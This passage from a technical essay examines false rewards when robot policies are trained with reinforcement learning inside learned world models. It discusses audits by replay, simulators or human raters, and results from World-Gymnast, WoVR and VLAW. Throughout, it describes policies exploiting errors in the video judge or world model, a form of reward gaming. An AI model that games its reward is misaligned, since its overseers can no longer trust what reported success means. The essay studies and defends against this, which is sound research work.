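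Counting every rewarded rollout equally can understate the effect of false rewards, because GRPO gives more weight to rare successes. Suppose there are 100 groups of eight rollouts. In 50 groups, one rollout is rewarded, and 40% of those rewards are false. In the other 50, four rollouts are rewarded, and 10% of those rewards are false. Overall, 40 of 250 rewards (16%) are false. But the only success in a group has an advantage of about +2.6, while each success in a group with four has an advantage of +1, so false successes receive 22% of the total positive advantage. Sampling rewarded rollouts in proportion to their advantage and checking them would estimate the 22% figure.

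Checks can also correct an imagined success rate. SureSim, which Wan and colleagues describe, pairs a small number of real trials with simulated ones and shifts the simulated success rate by the average difference. The pairs must come from a random sample of all rollouts, including those the judge failed, because the judge may also miss successes. The correction is precise only while the world model and judge are mostly right. In the earlier example of 1,000 rollouts, the policy truly succeeded 30% of the time, and the judge passed 5% of failures early in training and 40% later. With 100 paired checks, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 2.4 points early on and 4.8 points later. The 100 real trials alone give a standard error of 4.6 points, so the imagined rollouts no longer help later in training.

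### Why the estimate expires

An audit describes the policy that produced the sample, and training can change that policy quickly. In *World-Gymnast*'s version of GRPO, an update gains nothing by making a rewarded action more than 1.28 times as likely as before. A full rollout has eight chunks of five actions, so if every chunk reached that limit, a single update would make the rollout about seven times as likely. Few rollouts will change nearly that much in one update, but training involves many updates.

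Wan and colleagues describe the same problem for conformal margins. A conformal margin is a range around a judge's score, set from labelled rollouts so that it contains the true outcome a stated fraction of the time. This guarantee holds only while new rollouts come from the same pool as the labelled ones, and training a policy on the score changes the pool. They infer that SureSim's correction, which its developers tested on one frozen policy, would also need recomputing after each round of training. Wu and colleagues add that a simulator tuned on familiar checkpoints may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits an artefact.

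A researcher who wants a 5% bound throughout training therefore needs about 60 clean checks at every checkpoint, not 60 in total.

### What to do when a check fails

The simplest response to a failed check is to cancel that rollout's reward, but this works only if the checks cover most of the rewarded rollouts. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 rewarded rollouts are false successes and a researcher checks 100. About 20 fail, and cancelling their rewards lowers the share of false successes from 20% to 19.8%. Checking most rollouts is feasible in a simulator, and the world model still saves simulator time because attempts that failed in imagination don't need checking. On a physical robot, a failed check is more useful as a warning, after which the researcher can stop training or go back to the last checkpoint that passed.

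Another response is to retrain the judge on the corrected label. This helps if the generated video shows the failure and the judge misread it. If the video shows a convincing success, retraining teaches the judge to reject frames that look just like a real success. The judge may then learn to recognise subtle signs of hallucination, or it may start to reject real successes.

Retraining the world model addresses generator error more directly, but it requires a recording of what actually happens when the actions are carried out. Replaying the actions on a robot provides that recording, while having a person watch the generated video does not.

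When an imagined success fails a check, watching its generated video shows whether to retrain the judge or the world model. If the failure is visible in the video, the error is probably the judge's, but if the video shows a convincing success, the world model is probably at fault.

### People, robots and simulators as checkers

| Checker | Judge errors | Generator errors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
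| A person watching the generated video | Catches most | Catches those with visible flaws | Cannot see the real outcome |
| A robot replaying the actions | Catches them | Catches them | The starting state is hard to reproduce |
| A classical simulator replaying the actions | Catches them | Catches them if its physics is right | Has errors of its own |

According to Wan and colleagues, VeoEval runs Google DeepMind's robot policies inside Veo, a video generator, under ordinary, unfamiliar and deliberately adversarial conditions, and a person scores each generated rollout. They see the scorer's job as judging outcome preservation, meaning whether the rollout ends as the real attempt would have. But a person who sees only the generated video has to guess the real outcome. An experienced operator might doubt a grip on the very corner of a block, but would have little reason to doubt a grip that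 looks sound.

*GigaWorld-1* (2026) uses a model trained on human ratings to judge far more rollouts than people could watch. Annotators rate generated rollouts on a four-level scale that combines task success with video quality, and a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL model predicts their ratings from three camera views. On more than 5,000 videos, the model's rating matched the human rating 87.8% of the time and was within one level 99.2% of the time. Quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower at 0.73, probably because many videos received the same rating. The benchmark built on this scale covers over 324,000 rollouts.

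These figures measure how well a model imitates people, not how well people predict what a robot would do. The combined scale is also hard to use for auditing rewards, because a middling rating could mean either a failed task or a flawed video.

An experiment in *VLAW* suggests that people who see only generated video could mistake many failures for successes. The researchers took 50 real clips in which the robot handled an object, 30 successful and 20 not. They replayed the recorded actions in the world model and labelled what the generated video showed. With a world model fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations, the video showed 11 of the 20 failures as successes.

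Replaying an imagined rollout on a robot can expose such errors if the robot starts from the same state. A block one centimetre out of place may make a sound sequence of actions fail. If 12% of imagined successes are false, and 10% of the genuine ones also fail on replay because the scene is slightly different, about 21% of checks will fail. Replaying the actions of real successes would show how often genuine successes fail this way. Letting the policy choose new actions on the robot avoids the problem, since it can adjust to what it sees, but that tests the policy and not the particular rollout that earned reward.

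Researchers have partly automated the resetting. *World-Gymnast* tested its policies on AutoEval, a public platform with two robot setups. Each setup pairs opposite tasks, such as opening and closing a drawer, and a separate policy resets the scene between trials. This works for measuring average success rates but won't put every object back exactly where it was. Some imagined starting points are even harder to recreate, because for one version of *World-Gymnast* the researchers used an image editor to add distracting objects to a tenth of the starting images. Anyone replaying those rollouts on a robot would have to build the scenes first.

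A classical simulator can restore a starting state exactly and repeat an attempt thousands of times. Its weakness is its physics, particularly with contact and soft materials. *VLAW* uses tasks such as scooping peanuts and wiping a whiteboard with a tissue, which it describes as hard to model in traditional simulators.

### World-Gymnast and SIMPLER

SIMPLER is a simulator whose scenes copy real robot setups. *World-Gymnast* trained one policy in SIMPLER and another in its own world model, where GPT-4o gave a reward of 0 or 1, and tested both on AutoEval's robots. It also tested the starting policy, which had learned only by imitation, and a version trained further by imitation on imagined successes that a VLM had approved. The table gives success rates on the physical robots, with standard errors.

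| Task | Imitation only | Plus approved imagined successes | Reinforcement learning in SIMPLER | Reinforcement learning in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 ± 10% | 30 ± 10% | 34 ± 7% | 58 ± 4% |
| Close the drawer | 62 ± 6% | 60 ± 8% | 74 ± 5% | 62 ± 6% |
| Eggplant into the blue sink | 4 ± 4% | 10 ± 3% | 32 ± 10% | 72 ± 10% |
| Eggplant into the yellow basket | 8 ± 4% | 17 ± 17% | 40 ± 10% | 78 ± 2% |

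The policy trained in the world model did better than the SIMPLER policy on three of the four tasks, even though SIMPLER's training scenes included copies of all four and the world model's training tasks included none of them. The large gains on the eggplant tasks make it unlikely that most of the imagined rewards there were false, although the researchers did not measure what share were false.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of SIMPLER's physics, because the two policies were also trained with different rewards. The starting policy completed so few tasks in SIMPLER that a reward of 0 or 1 gave it almost nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore gave partial rewards at each step, adding 0.1 for each of five conditions the policy met, such as grasping or lifting the object, and 1 for success. A policy that held the object in the air could earn up to 0.5 per step. Depending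 on how an episode ends, that may teach the policy to keep holding the object instead of putting it down.

The comparison also doesn't test SIMPLER as an auditor. An auditor has to be right only about the rollouts it checks, while a training world has to be right wherever the policy's search takes it. A policy that never trained in SIMPLER has also had no chance to exploit SIMPLER's errors. To test it as an auditor, researchers would replay the same actions in SIMPLER and on the robot and count how often the outcomes match. *World-Gymnast* shows one such sequence, for opening a drawer, in which the video from a retrained world model looks closer to the real recording than SIMPLER's does, but one sequence isn't enough to estimate an error rate.

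### Retraining the world model on the improved policy

Researchers more often use real rollouts to retrain the world model than to check particular imagined successes. WoVR provides the clearest evidence on this. Jiang and colleagues used LIBERO as the reference environment and trained in two stages:

1. They recorded 1,500 rollouts of the starting policy in LIBERO and trained a world model on them.
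2. They improved the policy inside that world model.
3. They recorded 1,000 rollouts of the improved policy in LIBERO and used them to refine the world model.
4. They continued training the policy in the refined world model.

Jiang and colleagues plotted both imagined success and success in LIBERO during training. Before the refinement, imagined success could keep rising while LIBERO success lagged behind. Afterwards, the gap narrowed. Exploitation would produce the earlier gap, and one would hope to see it narrow after retraining.

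However, they show the gap only as curves, without numbers, and the two curves may not measure quite the same thing. Some training rollouts start partway through a task, while the evaluation presumably runs each task from the beginning. The trend is therefore better evidence than the distance between the curves at any one moment.

Starting rollouts mid-task is itself a defence, because it leaves less generated video for errors to build up in before the gripper reaches the object. For each task, Jiang and colleagues chose a moment shortly before the starting policy typically fails. They gave the world model the first frame of the episode and the four recorded frames leading up to that moment, and the model generated the rest. In their example, a rollout from the start of the task showed a success although the real attempt had failed, while a rollout from the later moment correctly showed the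 failure.

They then compared versions of the system on two LIBERO suites:

| Version | Spatial | Object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 63.6% | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| World model trained on 1,500 rollouts of the starting policy | 75.4% | 76.2% | 75.8% |
| World model trained on 2,500 rollouts of the starting policy | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.5% |
| Full system without mid-task starts | 81.6% | 77.8% | 79.7% |
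| Full system (1,500 rollouts of the starting policy and 1,000 of the improved one) | 84.2% | 80.8% | 82.5% |

The third and last rows use the same amount of data, so the 5.0-point difference comes from which policy's rollouts the world model learned from. Adding 1,000 more rollouts of the old policy raised the average by only 1.7 points. If each suite's rate comes from 500 trials, as in Wang and colleagues' tests, the 5.0-point difference is nearly three standard errors. The 2.8-point gain from the mid-task starts is about one and a half standard errors, so it is less certain.

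The comparison doesn't show how the fresh data helped. The data may have removed false successes, stopped the world model from wrongly showing successes as failures, or both. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, the refinement updates the world model but not the judge, so a policy that exploits the judge's misreadings could keep doing so.

The full system also raised success rates on physical robots, in tests with 90 trials per policy on each arm. On a Franka arm, average success over three tasks was 51.1% for the starting policy, 64.5% after training with WMPO and 80.0% with WoVR. On the less precise AgileX Piper arm, the figures were 15.5%, 18.9% and 28.9%. These final success rates don't measure how much exploitation fell.

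### Loops that use a physical robot

*VLAW* runs a similar loop without a simulator. In each of two rounds, the researchers ran the policy on the robot 50 times for each of five kinds of task. When they reset the scene after each run, they recorded whether the policy had succeeded. They used these rollouts to fine-tune the world model, and in the first round the judge as well. Then they generated 500 imagined rollouts per task, kept those the judge passed, and trained the policy to imitate them along with the real successes.

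In the replay test on 50 clips, training on the real rollouts reduced the number of real failures that the world model showed as successes from 11 of 20 to 1. That fall is too large to put down to luck, and it concerns failed attempts, which expert demonstrations mostly lack. With only 20 failures tested, though, the true error rate could still be almost a quarter. The number of real successes shown as failures rose from 2 of 30 to 4, which could easily be chance. The clips also replay recorded actions for only five seconds each, so they don't test the actions a policy would choose after a long search for reward inside the world model.

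Average success on the robot rose from 46.0% to 86.8% over the two rounds. A baseline that imitated only the successful real rollouts, with no world model, reached 75.2%. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on the imagined rollouts, which added 11.6 points. That difference is more than three standard errors, with 250 trials per policy.

*World-Gymnast* collected about 100 real trajectories for each of four tasks, retrained its world model on them and continued training the policy. The policy's success at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 95%, but this doesn't show that the real trajectories helped, because the experiment lacked a control with the same extra training in the original world model. Another of the paper's experiments reached 100% on the same task with no new robot data by continuing reinforcement learning in the original world model from an image of the test scene,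 although performance on other tasks generally fell.

In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), the world model predicts both the next frames and whether the task has succeeded, so there is no separate judge. Rollouts from each improved policy go back into the world model's training data. If they carry success labels, one round of retraining could correct errors in both the predicted frames and the success judgments. After two rounds, real-robot success improved by 36.7% and 26.6% on two tasks. These gains come from the whole loop, so they don't show how much the returned rollouts contributed.

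### Testing verification by itself

These four studies use real or reference rollouts as training data. None keeps the world model fixed and uses the checks only to cancel individual imagined successes, so none isolates the effect of verification. Other studies may have run such a test.

Retraining can use any real recording of the current policy, but an audit needs a random sample of rewarded rollouts. Replays of rewarded rollouts could serve both purposes, and they find false successes more often than runs from ordinary starting states. Suppose a policy succeeds half the time and 10% of its rewards are false. A thousand replays would record about 100 false successes, while 1,000 ordinary runs would include only about 56 failures that the world model and judge would have rewarded.

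An experiment in LIBERO could separate the effect of cancelling rewards from the effect of refining the world model, using 1,000 reference rollouts, the number Jiang and colleagues used to refine theirs. One copy of the policy would train with no checks. A second would lose the reward for each imagined success that failed on replay, and a third would keep its rewards but train in a world model refined on the same replays. With so few checks, the cancelled rewards would probably make little difference unless a high failure rate also sent training back to an earlier checkpoint. Measuring each copy's false-success share would require further replays, because a world model tends to predict the rollouts it was refined on better than new ones.
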